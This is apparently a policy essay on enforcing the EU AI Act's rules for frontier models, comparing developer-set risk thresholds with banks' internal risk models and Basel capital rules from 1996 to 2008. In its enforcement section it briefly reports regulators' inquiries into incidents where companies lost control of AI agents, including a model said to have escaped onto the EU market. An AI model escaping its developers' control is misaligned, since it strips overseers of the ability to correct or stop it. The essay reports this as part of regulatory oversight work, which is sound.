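Fines can reach €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, according to Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026). For a company with €20 billion in turnover, the maximum is €600 million, whereas California's penalty for breaking a framework stays at $1 million per violation. According to Help Net Security's *How to report an AI Act violation in the EU* (2026), Edwin Weijdema of the software company Veeam expects the threat of having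 to stop using a system to matter more than the fines.

### Can the Commission reject a threshold?

The Commission can probably act against a provider whose threshold is too high, but neither the Act nor the Code sets a maximum, so it would have to rely on their general wording. It would face this difficulty with Birch, the provider in the earlier example, which set its cyber threshold at 16 out of 20 simulated attacks and released to everyone a model that completed 13.

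If Birch had signed the Code, its threshold would meet the formal requirements, because it is measurable, it concerns a capability and the model has not reached it. But the tier would also have to be "appropriate", which the Code defines as "suitable and necessary to achieve the intended purpose" of assessing or reducing systemic risk. Birch would have to justify how its tiers keep the risk acceptable, with a margin for error. If 13 successful attacks already show that the model could help a criminal gang shut down hospitals, a threshold of 16 doesn't serve that purpose. The Commission could then conclude that Birch had not followed the Code.

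That conclusion would not be enough for a fine. The legal duty comes from Article 55, so the Commission would still have to show that Birch had failed to assess and mitigate systemic risk. Birch could reply that it had followed the Code, but Samwald and colleagues state that adherence is not "conclusive evidence" of compliance. CSET describes the Code as giving signatories a "presumption of conformity", which is stronger than the Code's own wording. If a court agreed with CSET, the Commission would have a harder case against a signatory whose documents met the Code's requirements.

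If Birch had not signed, the Commission couldn't accuse it of breaking the Code's rule on tiers and would rely on Article 55 directly. Birch would then have to show in some other way that it had dealt with the risk. The Commission could use the Code as evidence of what a careful developer does, but Birch could answer that it had never agreed to those methods. A company that doesn't sign therefore has more freedom to design its own approach but less certainty that the Commission will accept it.

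Under Article 93, the Commission can request measures to comply with Articles 53 and 54, which cover documentation and copyright, among other things, but the clause doesn't mention Article 55. To require safeguards against a systemic risk, the Commission must first evaluate the model and find a "serious and substantiated concern". The clause on restricting or withdrawing a model doesn't require this, only that the measure meet the general requirement of being "necessary and appropriate". This is odd because withdrawing a model is usually more drastic than adding a safeguard. A court would probably expect strong evidence for either.

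In practice, the Commission would therefore argue about Birch's model more than its threshold of 16. It could run its own simulated attacks, show that the model is dangerous and require Birch to limit access to vetted customers. Birch's framework might still set the threshold at 16, but that would no longer matter for this model. Alternatively, Birch could offer to restrict access to any model that completes 10 attacks, and the Commission could make that commitment binding. No provider seems to have tested any of this in court.

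### Who controls the definitions

Martino Lena (2026) argues in *How the EU AI Office Can See the Choices* that the Office enforces definitions it has "little power over". Companies decide what counts as a conclusive test or an adequate justification, and they often present these decisions as purely technical.

One of Martino Lena's examples comes from OpenAI's evaluation of GPT-6 Astra, which sometimes refused to do dangerous tasks during tests of its abilities. OpenAI counted the refusals as successes, assuming the model could have done the tasks. Suppose a model solves 60 of 100 tasks, fails 20 and refuses 20. It scores 80% if refusals count as successes, 60% if they count as failures and 75% if testers leave them out. If the threshold is 70%, whether the model crosses it depends on the scoring rule. OpenAI chose the cautious rule and disclosed it, but Martino Lena argues that OpenAI did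 not present the choice as a judgement about which error to prefer.

Martino Lena proposes that the AI Office keep a public list of the points where developers have to make such judgements, and that each developer state what it decided and why. The Office could then see which companies are outliers, but this would do less about a lenient choice that every company makes, because none would stand out. She does not want regulators to set fixed standards, which she considers too optimistic when the technology changes so quickly.

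CSET gives a partial reply. It accepts that providers decide how much risk is acceptable, but argues that they have to do so in advance, so they can't adjust their tolerance just before a release. This does constrain them, because a company that has promised to restrict models above 10 attacks would find it hard to justify raising the threshold to 16 after a model scores 13.

However, CSET overstates how firm the constraint is. The Code requires a company to settle its framework at least two weeks before a model goes on the market, but it also allows updates and sets no separate waiting period for them. A company could arguably approve a higher tier on Monday, release the model on Tuesday and send the AI Office the new framework the following Monday, within the limit of five business days. The Commission might answer that the two-week rule covers updates too. In any case, the company must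 explain the change in a log and normally has to justify the release to the Office by the release date, so a late change would be hard to hide.

The Office also has more influence over definitions than Martino Lena's argument suggests. Signatories agree to read the Code in line with the Office's guidance, so the Office could explain what it considers an adequate margin or an acceptable way to score refusals. Arab48 reports that Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's head of technology policy, has said the Commission advises companies on how to evaluate their models and how long this should take. Such guidance could gradually narrow the companies' choices without a new law, though a company could still challenge it in court.

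### Enforcement since August 2026

Before August 2026 the Commission had to rely on companies' goodwill. In May, OpenAI offered it access to GPT-5.5 Cyber, but four or five meetings with Anthropic had not led to access to its Mythos model, according to The Decoder's *The EU wants to regulate AI but needs OpenAI and Anthropic*. The Commission was also short of staff, which Transformer's *Hiring struggles are plaguing the EU AI Office* attributes to low pay and slow procedures. The article describes a time when the Office had not yet found a head for its safety unit. As enforcement began, the Commission was adding 38 staff, according to KIRO 7's *EU to crack down on AI deepfakes, illicit imagery and hacking*.

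The AI Office sent its first formal information requests on 29 August, according to Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers*. Some went to developers of the most advanced models and concerned security, external evaluations and monitoring after release. Others went to more than 30 companies that had not published the required summaries of their training data. Arab48 instead reports that the 30-odd companies were asked about safety and security. Mondaq's version seems more likely because it separates the two sets of requests, but the Commission hasn't named the recipients. A request doesn't mean a company has done anything wrong.

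etailment's *EU-Kommission* (2026) reports that in September a Commission spokesman said it was high time providers got their most advanced models under control. The Commission was also building secure facilities to test models itself and was discussing this with Anthropic and OpenAI. It will need such facilities to use Article 92 fully, because a legal right to a model's weights is of little use without somewhere safe to run them.

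By October, Virkkunen had confirmed that the Commission was looking into OpenAI and Anthropic, according to Punto Informatico's *Commissione europea avvia indagine su Anthropic e OpenAI*. The AI Office asked both companies about incidents in which they had lost control of AI agents. Some lawyers argue that the Act doesn't apply to models still in testing, because its duties fall on providers that put a model on the market. A Commission official agreed that the Commission would not apply the rules during testing, but said they would apply once a model escaped and affected the EU market, as happened with Hugging Face.

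The official's reading makes sense as policy, because an escaped model can do harm whether or not anyone is selling it. But its legal basis is weaker, and it would let the Commission act only after the escape. The Code also covers risks during development, though a company can answer that it accepted those commitments voluntarily. As of early December, the Commission does not appear to have used these powers to fine any developer or withdraw a model.

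Most outsiders have no formal way to bring cases to the Commission's attention. Help Net Security reports that the public complaints tool excludes the duties on general-purpose models. Businesses that build products on someone else's model can complain about its provider, and engineers and contractors can report anonymously. The anonymous channel may prove the most useful, because a company's own testers are probably best placed to say that a threshold is too high.

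Hungary wants the EU to get involved earlier. In October it circulated an informal paper proposing a Frontier AI Safety Team of EU experts, who could join companies' work during development and testing, assess risks and, if necessary, slow or stop a dangerous model, according to 444's *Tanács Zoltán* (2026). Calea Europeană's *UE are nevoie de un plan de intervenție în cazul incidentelor grave* reports that the evaluators would be independent and have security clearance, and that national contact points would respond when a company lost control of a model. Finland and Estonia have separately asked for an independent European capacity to evaluate the most advanced models.

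Hungary's technology minister, Zoltán Tanács, told a meeting of EU ministers on 1 December that companies' voluntary promises are not enough. He also called for an international agreement, according to UA.News' *EU ministers call for global AI safety pact*. He proposed a team that could stop a model even if its developer considered it safe, so the developer's own threshold would no longer be decisive. But the team would work mostly inside American companies, and during testing, when the Commission says it won't apply the Act. The EU would probably need either a new law or those companies' consent.

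## Banks' own models of trading losses, 1996 to 2008

In January 1996, bank supervisors from twelve rich countries agreed to let banks use their own statistical models to calculate how much capital they needed against trading losses. The supervisors decided how strict the calculation had to be, which California and the EU have not done for AI thresholds. The supervisors could also compare each bank's predictions with its actual losses.

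Capital is a bank's assets minus its debts. A bank with $100 of assets and $92 of deposits and other debts has $8 of capital, so it can lose up to $8 and still repay everyone. Governments set a minimum because a bank's failure also hurts people outside it. Taxpayers may have to pay for a rescue, and the failure may damage the wider economy (Weber 2010, *New Governance, Financial Regulation, and Challenges to Legitimacy*). The Basel Accord, an international agreement from 1988, set the minimum at 8% of a bank's assets, weighted by risk.

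### Why supervisors accepted the banks' models

The 1988 Accord mostly covered the risk that borrowers fail to repay, and largely ignored market risk, the risk of losing money when prices move. In 1993 the Basle Committee on Banking Supervision (now spelled Basel), which had drafted the Accord, proposed a standard formula for market risk. Banks asked to use their own models instead. The Committee's *Amendment to the capital accord to incorporate market risks* (1996) let them choose between the formula and an internal model, meaning a bank's own model that its supervisor has approved for calculating capital.

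Most of the banks' models estimated value-at-risk (VaR), the loss that a portfolio should exceed only with a stated small probability over a stated period. If a bank's one-day VaR is $20 million at 99% confidence, it should lose more than that on about one trading day in 100. *Basel III C*, a Yale case study by McNamara, Braun-Munzinger and Metrick (2014), reports that VaR became popular after J.P. Morgan released its RiskMetrics model in 1994. RiskMetrics uses past prices to estimate how much each type of risk varies and how closely the types move together.

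In an invented example, an American company owns a foreign government bond. At 99% confidence, its value-at-risk (VaR) is $3 million from a rise in interest rates and $4 million from a fall in the foreign currency. If the two losses always happen together, the total VaR is $7 million. If they are unrelated, the usual formula gives √(3² + 4²) = $5 million, because large losses from both are unlikely to happen at once. The assumption about correlation therefore changes the same bond's VaR by $2 million.

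The Basel Committee's 1995 draft would have made banks add up their value-at-risk (VaR) figures for interest rates, currencies, shares and commodities. Banks asked for more flexibility. The final version let them use their own estimates of the correlations between these categories, provided that the supervisor was satisfied with how the banks produced the estimates.

The Committee trusted banks this far partly because it worried that a rigid formula would discourage them from developing better ways to manage risk. Internal models also usually gave lower capital requirements than the formula, as McNamara and colleagues note, so banks had a reason to invest in them. Weber emphasises that supervisors knew much less than banks about increasingly complicated portfolios, and hoped to close the gap by using the banks' own tools. People now make much the same argument for letting AI developers design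 their own evaluations.

### What the supervisors kept for themselves

The Basle Committee's *Overview of the Amendment to the Capital Accord to incorporate market risks* (1996) sets out the parts of the calculation that banks could not change. They had to calculate VaR every day, at 99% confidence, for a price shock equivalent to ten trading days, using at least a year of past data. Each bank had to hold capital equal to the higher of the previous day's VaR and three times its average VaR over the previous 60 business days.

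| Decision | What supervisors fixed | What the bank decided |
|---|---|---|
| Which risks count | Movements in interest rates, exchange rates, share prices and commodity prices | Which detailed factors to model, within guidelines |
| Where the threshold lies | 99% confidence, ten days, a multiplier of at least three | Nothing |
| Which test | A minimum of one year's data, and a count of days when losses exceeded VaR | The model, its data and its correlations |
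| Who judges the result | The supervisor approves the model and reviews its record | The bank calculates VaR and explains its misses |
| What follows | More capital, or loss of permission to use the model | How to fix the model |

Banks complained that the multiplier of three was too high, and some said their models were precise enough not to need one. The Committee replied that a daily estimate had to be scaled up to provide a cushion against losses that might build up over a long period. It also listed reasons to distrust the models. Extreme price movements are more common than the usual bell curve predicts, and correlations can change abruptly. Many models also used simplified valuations of complicated products such as options, and none could adequately capture exceptional events.

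The Committee applied the same minimum multiplier to every bank, whereas the EU's Code of Practice lets each AI developer choose the size of its safety margin.

### From VaR to capital

Suppose a bank's one-day VaR has been $20 million on each of the last 60 trading days. The bank can convert this to a ten-day VaR by multiplying it by the square root of ten, about 3.16, which gives $63.2 million. It doesn't multiply by ten because gains and losses partly cancel out over time. This shortcut assumes that each day's price movement is independent of the last and that prices stay equally volatile.

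Three times this average is about $190 million. That is more than the previous day's ten-day VaR of $63.2 million, so the bank must hold about $190 million of capital against its market risk.

A poor backtesting record can then raise the multiplier. Backtesting compares a model's predictions with what then happened, and a day when the bank loses more than its VaR is called an exception. If the bank has seven exceptions in 250 trading days, roughly a year, the multiplier normally rises from 3 to 3.65. The capital requirement becomes $63.2 million × 3.65, or about $231 million, which is about $41 million more than with a multiplier of 3.

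### Green, yellow and red

A perfectly accurate 99% model should have 2.5 exceptions in 250 days on average, but it can have more by chance. The Basle Committee's *Supervisory framework for the use of "backtesting"* (1996) therefore divides the results into three zones.

| Zone | Exceptions in 250 days | Added to the multiplier | Chance if the model covers 99% of days | Chance if it covers 98% | Chance if it covers 97% |
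|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Green | 0 to 4 | 0 | 89.2% | 43.9% | 12.8% |
| Yellow | 5 to 9 | 0.40, 0.50, 0.65, 0.75 or 0.85, rising with each exception | 10.8% | 53.1% | 65.1% |
| Red | 10 or more | 1.00 | 0.03% | 3.0% | 22.1% |

The chances come from the binomial formula, which treats each day as independent of the others. For a model that covers only 98% of days, the chance of exactly *k* exceptions is C(250, *k*) × 0.02^*k* × 0.98^(250 − *k*), where C(250, *k*) is the number of ways to choose *k* days out of 250. The chances of zero, one, two, three and four exceptions are 0.6%, 3.3%, 8.3%, 14.0% and 17.7%, so a model expected to have twice as many exceptions as it should would still land in the green zone 43.9% of the time.

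A stricter cut-off would catch more bad models but also wrongly flag more good ones. If the yellow zone started at three exceptions, an accurate model would fall in the yellow or red zone 45.7% of the time. The Committee acknowledged this limitation but preferred an imperfect test to relying on a supervisor's judgement alone.

In the yellow zone, a bank's multiplier would normally rise unless the bank showed that its model was sound. The supervisor could accept an explanation such as an unexpected burst of volatility, but a basic mistake in the model was supposed to lead to a higher multiplier. In the red zone, the increase was supposed to be automatic except in the most extraordinary circumstances. These rules were much clearer than the position in California, where nobody has settled who gets the benefit of the doubt when a developer's framework is ambiguous.

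One contributor to *Panel Discussion*, a collection of statements on the new rules, objected that the consequences of failing the test were vague and largely up to the regulator. The contributor also questioned treating a year as 250 independent experiments. Markets often stay turbulent for weeks, so seven exceptions in a fortnight may have a single cause, while seven spread over a year suggest a persistent fault. But the contributor thought it was probably good that the rules didn't define a good model, since there are few firm rules for estimating risk.

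The penalties were also fairly mild. If trading results follow a bell curve, a model that covers 97% of days produces a VaR about a fifth too low. The bank in the example would report $16.2 million instead of $20 million, and its capital requirement would fall from $190 million to $154 million. It should expect seven or eight exceptions a year. Seven would raise its requirement to $187 million, still slightly less than a bank with an accurate model would hold.

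The Committee designed the increases in required capital to bring a weak model back to the 99% standard, so they mostly removed the benefit of understating risk but added no further penalty. A supervisor could also order the bank to improve its model or stop using it, and that threat may have mattered more.

### How the models performed

Before the crisis, banks' models mostly looked too cautious. In *How Accurate Are Value-at-Risk Models at Commercial Banks?* (2002), Berkowitz and O'Brien compared daily VaR forecasts with daily trading results at six large US banks from 1998 to early 2000. At most of the banks, losses exceeded VaR on fewer than the 1% of days expected from a 99% model. But those days tended to come close together, particularly in the second half of 1998, and some of the losses were far larger than VaR. A simple statistical forecast based only on each bank's past trading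 results tracked changes in volatility better than the banks' elaborate models.

Part of the apparent caution may have come from how banks measured their results. The Basle Committee had warned that fees, which arrive fairly steadily, could hide a model's faults if banks counted them as trading income. A bank with a VaR of $20 million that lost $22 million on its positions but earned $3 million in fees would report a loss of $19 million and no exception. The Committee urged banks to develop a second test, based on what they would have gained or lost had they kept the previous day's positions unchanged.

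The models did much worse during the crisis. UBS, a large Swiss bank, had far more than ten exceptions in 2007 and again in 2008. If days are independent, an accurate model has only about a 3 in 10,000 chance of reaching ten in a year. Days in 2007 and 2008 clearly weren't independent, which makes bad luck somewhat more plausible than this figure implies, but two such years in a row are hard to reconcile with a sound model. Backtesting did detect the problem, but only by counting days on which the bank had already lost the money.

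Exceptions alone don't show whether a bank made an honest mistake. In *The Strategic Underreporting of Bank Risk* (2017), Begley, Purnanandam and Zheng examined whether banks understated their risk when they were short of capital. They compared each bank's equity with how often its losses exceeded its reported VaR in the following quarter. These exceptions became substantially more common after equity fell, especially when the whole financial system was under stress and at banks with large trading businesses.

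Turbulent markets could produce the same pattern without deliberate under-reporting, since they reduce a bank's capital and also make its model less accurate. As a further test, Begley and colleagues therefore used a jump in the Basel penalties, which changes how much a bank gains by under-reporting. The results again suggested that banks under-reported to save capital. This is good evidence that incentives affected the numbers across many banks, but it can't show that any particular bank cheated.

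Banks could adjust their models considerably without lying. McNamara and colleagues report that in 2013 the Basel Committee gave 17 large banks the same hypothetical trading portfolios. For one diversified portfolio, the banks' models produced capital requirements ranging from €6.3 million to €19.7 million. The main causes of the differences included how many years of data a bank used and how it combined different types of risk. Supervisors could make this comparison because the banks, unlike today's AI developers, were all estimating the same quantity.

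### The SEC's programme for investment banks

The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates American securities firms, extended the use of internal models to investment banks in 2004. Its voluntary programme directly supervised five groups: Bear Stearns, Goldman Sachs, Lehman Brothers, Merrill Lynch and Morgan Stanley. The firms' brokerage businesses could calculate their capital using mathematical models and scenario tests instead of the SEC's standard rule. In return, each parent company let the SEC supervise its whole group.

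The firms joined partly because the new method was more favourable to them, according to the SEC Office of Inspector General's *SEC's Oversight of Bear Stearns and Related Entities* (2008). They also needed a group-wide supervisor to avoid restrictions on their business in the EU. The SEC required a capital ratio of at least 10%, calculated by the Basel method, and enough cash and other liquid assets to survive for a year without unsecured loans. It set no limit on leverage, the ratio of a firm's assets to its capital.

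Bear Stearns met the capital and liquidity requirements until it collapsed. In early March 2008 it had $21 billion in liquid assets, more than four times the $5 billion required. Then rumours spread that it was short of cash, and lenders refused to renew even loans backed by good collateral. On 14 March it needed emergency funding from the Federal Reserve Bank of New York, and two days later J.P. Morgan agreed to buy it.

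Christopher Cox, the SEC's chairman, called the collapse of Bear Stearns a crisis of confidence in a well-capitalised firm. The SEC said no regulatory model had accounted for the possibility that secured lending could disappear. The SEC's inspector general was not convinced, because lenders might have been more willing to help a firm with more capital. Bear Stearns had about $33 of assets for every dollar of capital, so a 3% fall in the value of its assets could have wiped out its capital. Since late 2006, the firm had been preparing for a funding crisis that might last only 60 days, which suggests that the SEC's one-year test didn't reflect the danger the firm feared.

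More damagingly, the inspector general found that Bear Stearns' VaR models did not capture the risk that investors would demand much higher returns on several types of mortgage, even though mortgage securities were the bank's main business. When the bank joined the programme in 2005, its models also seem to have left out basic influences on mortgage losses, such as house prices and borrowers' credit scores. It added house prices only towards the end of 2007, when it already held large amounts of mortgage assets that it could no longer easily sell.

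Bear Stearns' traders and risk managers also used different models. The SEC received the risk managers' VaR figures, which could show a different level of risk from the one the traders thought they were taking. The inspector general's expert concluded that the firm used VaR more for reporting to regulators than for managing risk. This undermines one of the main arguments for internal models, that supervisors can rely on a firm's numbers because the firm relies on them too.

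SEC staff knew about many of these weaknesses. They knew that Bear Stearns's mortgage holdings were growing and sometimes exceeded the firm's own internal limits, but they did not try to restrict them. In 2006 they identified the kinds of risk that would soon cause the subprime crisis, but did not press Bear Stearns to test itself against a collapse of the subprime mortgage market. They also let the firms' internal auditors check the risk-management systems, although the SEC's rule required external auditors to do this.

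The SEC approved four of the five firms, including Bear Stearns, before it finished inspecting them. About 25 people worked on the programme. The inspector general recommended that the programme's staff be more sceptical of firms' risk models, but did not claim that poor supervision had caused Bear Stearns's collapse, a question outside the scope of the audit.

By late September 2008 the SEC's programme had almost no firms left to supervise. Lehman Brothers had announced its bankruptcy, Merrill Lynch had agreed to a takeover, and Goldman Sachs and Morgan Stanley were becoming bank holding companies under the Federal Reserve. The SEC closed the programme on 26 September. Cox said recent months had made it "abundantly clear that voluntary regulation does not work", according to American Banker's *SEC Ends Bank Program After Bear Stearns Report*.

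Cox's explanation is too simple. Joining was voluntary, but the firms that joined had accepted binding requirements and inspections. The inspector general found that staff often failed to use the influence they had. Bear Stearns also met the capital and liquidity rules, so a law making the same rules compulsory would not have required it to hold more capital or liquidity.

### Error, incentives or weak supervision

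A bank's model can fail because nobody knew how to estimate losses better, because the bank benefited from a low estimate, or because the supervisor accepted an estimate it had reason to doubt. The right remedy depends on which explanation fits the evidence.

Much of the banks' underestimation of trading losses was honest error. A value-at-risk (VaR) model estimates future losses from past prices, and the years before 2007 included no nationwide mortgage collapse. Even a bank that was not trying to hold less capital would have underestimated its risk. Better data and a larger capital multiplier would help with this kind of error, but punishing the bank would do little.

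Begley and colleagues found that exceptions rose after a bank's capital fell. Strategic reporting explains this more easily than error alone, because a low VaR is most valuable to a bank with little capital to spare. The evidence on Bear Stearns is more ambiguous. The firm lent heavily to a struggling hedge fund that it managed, and by mid-2007 it bore all the risk of further losses on those loans. The inspector general's expert thought the firm may have held less capital against such loans than the Basel rules required. That would have helped Bear Stearns, but the inspector general's report doesn't establish that this was the firm's motive.

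Weak supervision is the best-documented explanation for the failure of the SEC's programme. Even without a better model, the staff could see that the firm's mortgage holdings exceeded its own limits and that nobody had properly reviewed its mortgage models. Weber argues that relying on firms' models makes regulators vulnerable to capture, including a softer kind in which they come to see risk as the firms do. The SEC's staff may have been captured in this way, but a small team supervising five enormous firms could also have missed its chances to act without being captured.

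The three explanations can also reinforce each other. A bank short of capital has less reason to look for an error that understates its risk, and a supervisor who depends on the bank's expertise is less likely to find it. Supervisors later tightened the rules on internal models, including models of loan defaults.

### What daily losses can reveal

Backtesting worked as well as it did because banks trade every day. If a bank's losses exceed its VaR on 5% of days instead of 1%, the bank has only about a 0.5% chance of staying in the green zone over a year of 250 trading days. A supervisor who knows nothing about the model can therefore be fairly sure of catching an error this large within a year.

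Suppose a developer claims its AI model has a 1% chance each year of contributing to a catastrophe, and the true chance is 5%. The probability of ten years without a catastrophe is 90% if the developer is right (0.99^10) and 60% if it is wrong (0.95^10), so a decade without one would do little to show which figure is right. If a catastrophe did happen, the regulator would learn of the error too late to prevent it.

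Backtesting has the same weakness with rare events in banking. It counts how often losses exceed VaR, so a loss of $21 million and a loss of $2 billion each count as one exception, although the Basle Committee told supervisors to consider the size of losses too. It also tests one-day predictions, whereas the capital requirement depends on ten-day ones. The Committee thought a ten-day comparison was unlikely to mean much because large banks change their positions so often. Nobody could have predicted from any number of daily trading results that Bear Stearns' lenders would abandon it within a week.

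AI regulators could still use backtesting for predictions about frequent events. A developer that says its filters block 99% of requests for help with cyberattacks could have outsiders send thousands of such requests and count the failures. If 3% got through, the regulator would know the claim was wrong without waiting for an attack. But it wouldn't know how many of those failures would lead to real attacks, or how much damage those attacks would do.

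## Banks' own estimates of loan defaults, and the limits imposed later

From 2007, an international agreement called Basel II let large banks use their own models for loans as well as for trading. Supervisors again set the standard and left the measurements to the banks. But a loan may take years to go bad, so an estimate of defaults that was too low could go undetected for much longer than a low estimate of daily trading losses.

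The 1988 rules put loans into a few broad groups, each with a fixed capital charge. A bank could therefore earn more without holding more capital by lending to the riskiest borrowers in a group. Basel II let banks choose between a standard approach, which kept a fixed charge for most company loans, and an internal ratings-based approach, which used the bank's own estimate of a borrower's risk to determine how much capital the loan needed.

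| Decision | What supervisors fixed | What the bank decided |
|---|---|---|
| Which risks count | Losses from borrowers who default | Which facts about a borrower its model uses |
| Where the threshold lies | 99.9% confidence over one year | Nothing |
| Which test | The capital formula, including its correlations | The model for the probability of default and, in the advanced version, three other inputs |
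| Who judges the result | The supervisor approves each model | The bank checks the model every year |
| What follows | More capital for riskier loans | How to correct a model that proves wrong |

### The capital formula

A bank should cover its average yearly loss from defaults with its income and the money it sets aside for bad loans, and hold capital for losses above that average. The Basel Committee's *An Explanatory Note on the Basel II IRB Risk Weight Functions* (2005) says a bank's losses should exceed its capital only once in a thousand years, a confidence level of 99.9%. The Committee chose such a high level partly to allow for errors in the banks' own estimates.

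For a loan to a large company, the formula gives K, the capital requirement as a share of the loan:

K = [LGD × N((G(PD) + √R × G(0.999)) / √(1 − R)) − PD × LGD] × (1 + (M − 2.5) × b) / (1 − 1.5 × b)

- PD is the probability of default, the chance that the borrower defaults within a year. The bank always estimates this.
- LGD is the loss given default, the share of the loan that the bank would lose if the borrower defaulted during a downturn. The bank estimates it only in the advanced version. The simpler "foundation" version sets it at 45% for an ordinary unsecured loan.
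- M is the loan's remaining life in years, which the foundation version sets at 2.5.
- N(x) is the probability that a standard bell-curve variable falls below x. G is its inverse, so G(0.999) is the value that the variable stays below 99.9% of the time.
- R is the correlation, which measures how closely the borrower's fortunes follow the economy. It equals 0.12 × w + 0.24 × (1 − w), where w = (1 − e^(−50 × PD)) / (1 − e^(−50)).
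- b adjusts for the loan's length, and equals (0.11852 − 0.05478 × ln PD)², where ln is the natural logarithm.

The part of the formula inside N converts the bank's estimate for an average year into a default rate for a terrible one. It assumes that a company defaults when its assets are worth less than it owes, and that all companies depend to some degree on the same economy. Multiplying K by the exposure at default (the amount the borrower would owe when it defaulted) gives the capital in euros.

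Suppose a bank lends €100 million to a large company, without collateral, and uses the foundation version.

| Step | PD of 1% | PD of 0.5% |
|---|---|---|
| Correlation, R | 0.193 | 0.213 |
| Default probability in a one-in-a-thousand year | 14.0% | 9.8% |
| Loss in such a year, at 45% of the loan | €6.31 million | €4.40 million |
| Average yearly loss, which the formula subtracts | €0.45 million | €0.23 million |
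| Multiplier for the loan's length | 1.26 | 1.33 |
| Capital required | €7.39 million | €5.57 million |

By halving its estimate of the probability of default, the bank reduces its required capital by €1.82 million, or about a quarter. Under the standard approach, it would need €8 million regardless of its own view of the borrower. In the advanced version, the bank could also lower its estimate of the loss given default. Lowering that from 45% to 40% would cut the required capital from €7.39 million to €6.56 million, with the probability of default unchanged.

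A low estimate saves a bank the most on borrowers that already look safe. Lowering the estimated probability of default by the same half a percentage point, from 5% to 4.5%, would save only about €0.4 million.

### What German banks reported

The way Germany introduced Basel II let researchers check the banks' estimates. Behn, Haselmann and Vig (2021), in *The Limits of Model-Based Regulation*, used the central bank's register of loans of at least €1.5 million. Only 45 of the 1,603 banks in their data adopted the internal ratings-based approach, but they made about half the loans.

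A bank had to move its loans to the new approach in stages. It had to divide them into portfolios, such as loans to small firms or to a particular industry, and get its supervisor's approval for the models behind each one. It also had to show that it had already used a model internally for at least three years. Supervisors delayed models that lacked data or performed badly, and they had too few staff to examine everything at once. The process typically took five years.

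During those years, the same bank therefore had some loans whose capital requirements depended on its estimates and others whose requirements did not. It reported a probability of default for both. The study covers the 45 banks' estimates from 2008 to 2012.

| Average, 2008 to 2012 | Loans where the estimate set the capital | Loans still under the standard approach |
|---|---|---|
| Reported probability of default | 1.8% | 2.6% |
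| Share that defaulted within a year | 2.6% | 2.2% |
| Initial loss, as a share of the loan | 0.51% | 0.49% |
| Interest rate | 8.8% | 7.9% |

Banks underestimated defaults where a low estimate saved them capital and slightly overestimated them where it did not. Changes in the economy don't easily explain this, because models that rely on past data should predict too few defaults in a downturn and too many in a recovery. The estimates used to set capital were too low in all five years, which included both.

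The two groups might still have contained different kinds of borrowers, so Behn and colleagues compared loans to the same company in the same year from two or more of these banks, where one loan had moved to the new approach and another had not. Each bank was supposed to estimate the same thing, the company's chance of defaulting within a year. The estimates that affected capital were 22% to 29% lower than those that did not. At the median estimate of 0.38%, correcting a gap of that size would raise the capital requirement from 5.19% of an unsecured loan to between 5.85% and 6.09%.

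The approval process favoured models with more data and a better record, so supervisors probably did not approve the most optimistic models first, though this is hard to rule out completely. The approved models were also slightly better at ranking borrowers by their risk of default, even though they got the overall level of defaults wrong.

### Did the banks know?

The errors followed the banks' incentives quite closely. In the quarter of loans with the lowest estimates, where a small reduction saves the most capital, banks reported an average default probability of 0.06%, but 0.53% of the loans defaulted. In the quarter with the highest estimates, defaults were only about 1.2 times what the banks had reported. Banks with less capital to spare also reported lower probabilities for the same company in the same year than better-capitalised banks did.

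Interest rates are the most suggestive evidence that banks knew their reports understated the risk. Banks charged about 0.9 percentage points more on the loans they reported as safer, which makes little sense if they believed their own reports. The gap remained when Behn and colleagues compared loans to the same company in the same year. But they had to estimate the rates from repayments and company accounts, and the same-company comparison rests on only 1,677 observations. Part of the gap in that comparison could also come from loan terms or one bank's stronger bargaining position, since a company's chance of default is the same whichever bank lends to it.

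Banks' errors were larger on new lending than on existing loans. Under the new approach, estimates for loans made in the year after the reform understated 2009 defaults by about 0.8 percentage points more than estimates for loans made the year before. Loans under the standard approach showed no such difference. When an existing loan moved to the new approach, its estimate did not change significantly, so banks don't seem to have simply lowered the numbers on existing loans, which supervisors would probably have noticed. A model's inputs can include a loan officer's view of a company's management, so a bank can get a lower estimate from an approved model by ignoring bad impressions.

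There is also a more innocent explanation. Suppose five banks honestly assess a company and the most optimistic one offers it the cheapest loan. The company borrows from that bank, so only the lowest of the five default estimates enters the register. Behn and colleagues do not accuse the banks of fraud, and they can't rule out this explanation, though they think the interest rates suggest it isn't the full one.

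Whatever the cause, the banks held too little capital. On the unsecured part of these loans, using actual defaults instead of the banks' estimates would have raised the capital requirement from €45.6 billion to €80.3 billion. The banks' low default estimates weakened the supervisors' very strict 99.9% standard.

Supervisors approved these models and missed the problem partly because they examined hundreds of them one at a time, which left few defaults to judge each one by. Suppose a bank has 1,000 similar loans and reports a default probability of 0.5% when the truth is 1%. If the supervisor investigates whenever ten or more borrowers default in a year, and defaults are independent, it has a 54% chance of catching the error in any one year. It would also investigate a bank whose 0.5% estimate was correct about 3% of the time. Real defaults cluster in recessions, so the bank could blame a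 bad year on the economy. Supervisors also did not see the interest rates on individual loans.

Behn and colleagues say their results are consistent with supervisors being either naive or captured by the banks. Banks with more discretion had a wider gap between reported risk and actual losses. Those using the advanced version, who estimated the loss given default themselves, held less capital against loans that lost more.

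### Did Basel II help cause the 2008 crisis?

Banks' own models of loan defaults are hard to blame for the financial crisis, because most banks began using them only in 2007 or 2008. By then, they already held most of the mortgage loans and securities that would ruin some banks. The models for trading losses are more likely to have contributed, because banks had relied on those for years.

The German study can't answer this objection. Its default estimates start in 2008, and it covers loans to companies, not American mortgages. It shows that banks responded to an incentive to report less risk, but it doesn't test whether this made any bank fail. Behn, Haselmann and Vig (2025) go further in a later review, writing that large banks used their discretion over models to hold less capital and that the 2008 crisis was evidence of the resulting danger. That claim is reasonable for internal models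 in general, but their German data can't establish it for the loan models alone.

The political scientist Ranjit Lall argues instead, in *From Failure to Failure* (2012), that large international banks captured Basel II because they had access to the Committee while it was still settling the basic design, and other groups arrived too late to change much. The German results are consistent with this. Only the largest banks could afford the new approach, and they increased their lending by about 9% relative to the others.

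Large banks could benefit from the rules without having written them. The Basel Committee openly intended to reward banks that adopted the more advanced methods, while keeping total capital in the system roughly the same. Some of the advantage for large banks was therefore deliberate policy, and the Committee could have had its own reasons, such as wanting banks to manage risk better. Among the German banks that used models, the larger ones reported somewhat higher default probabilities for the same company.

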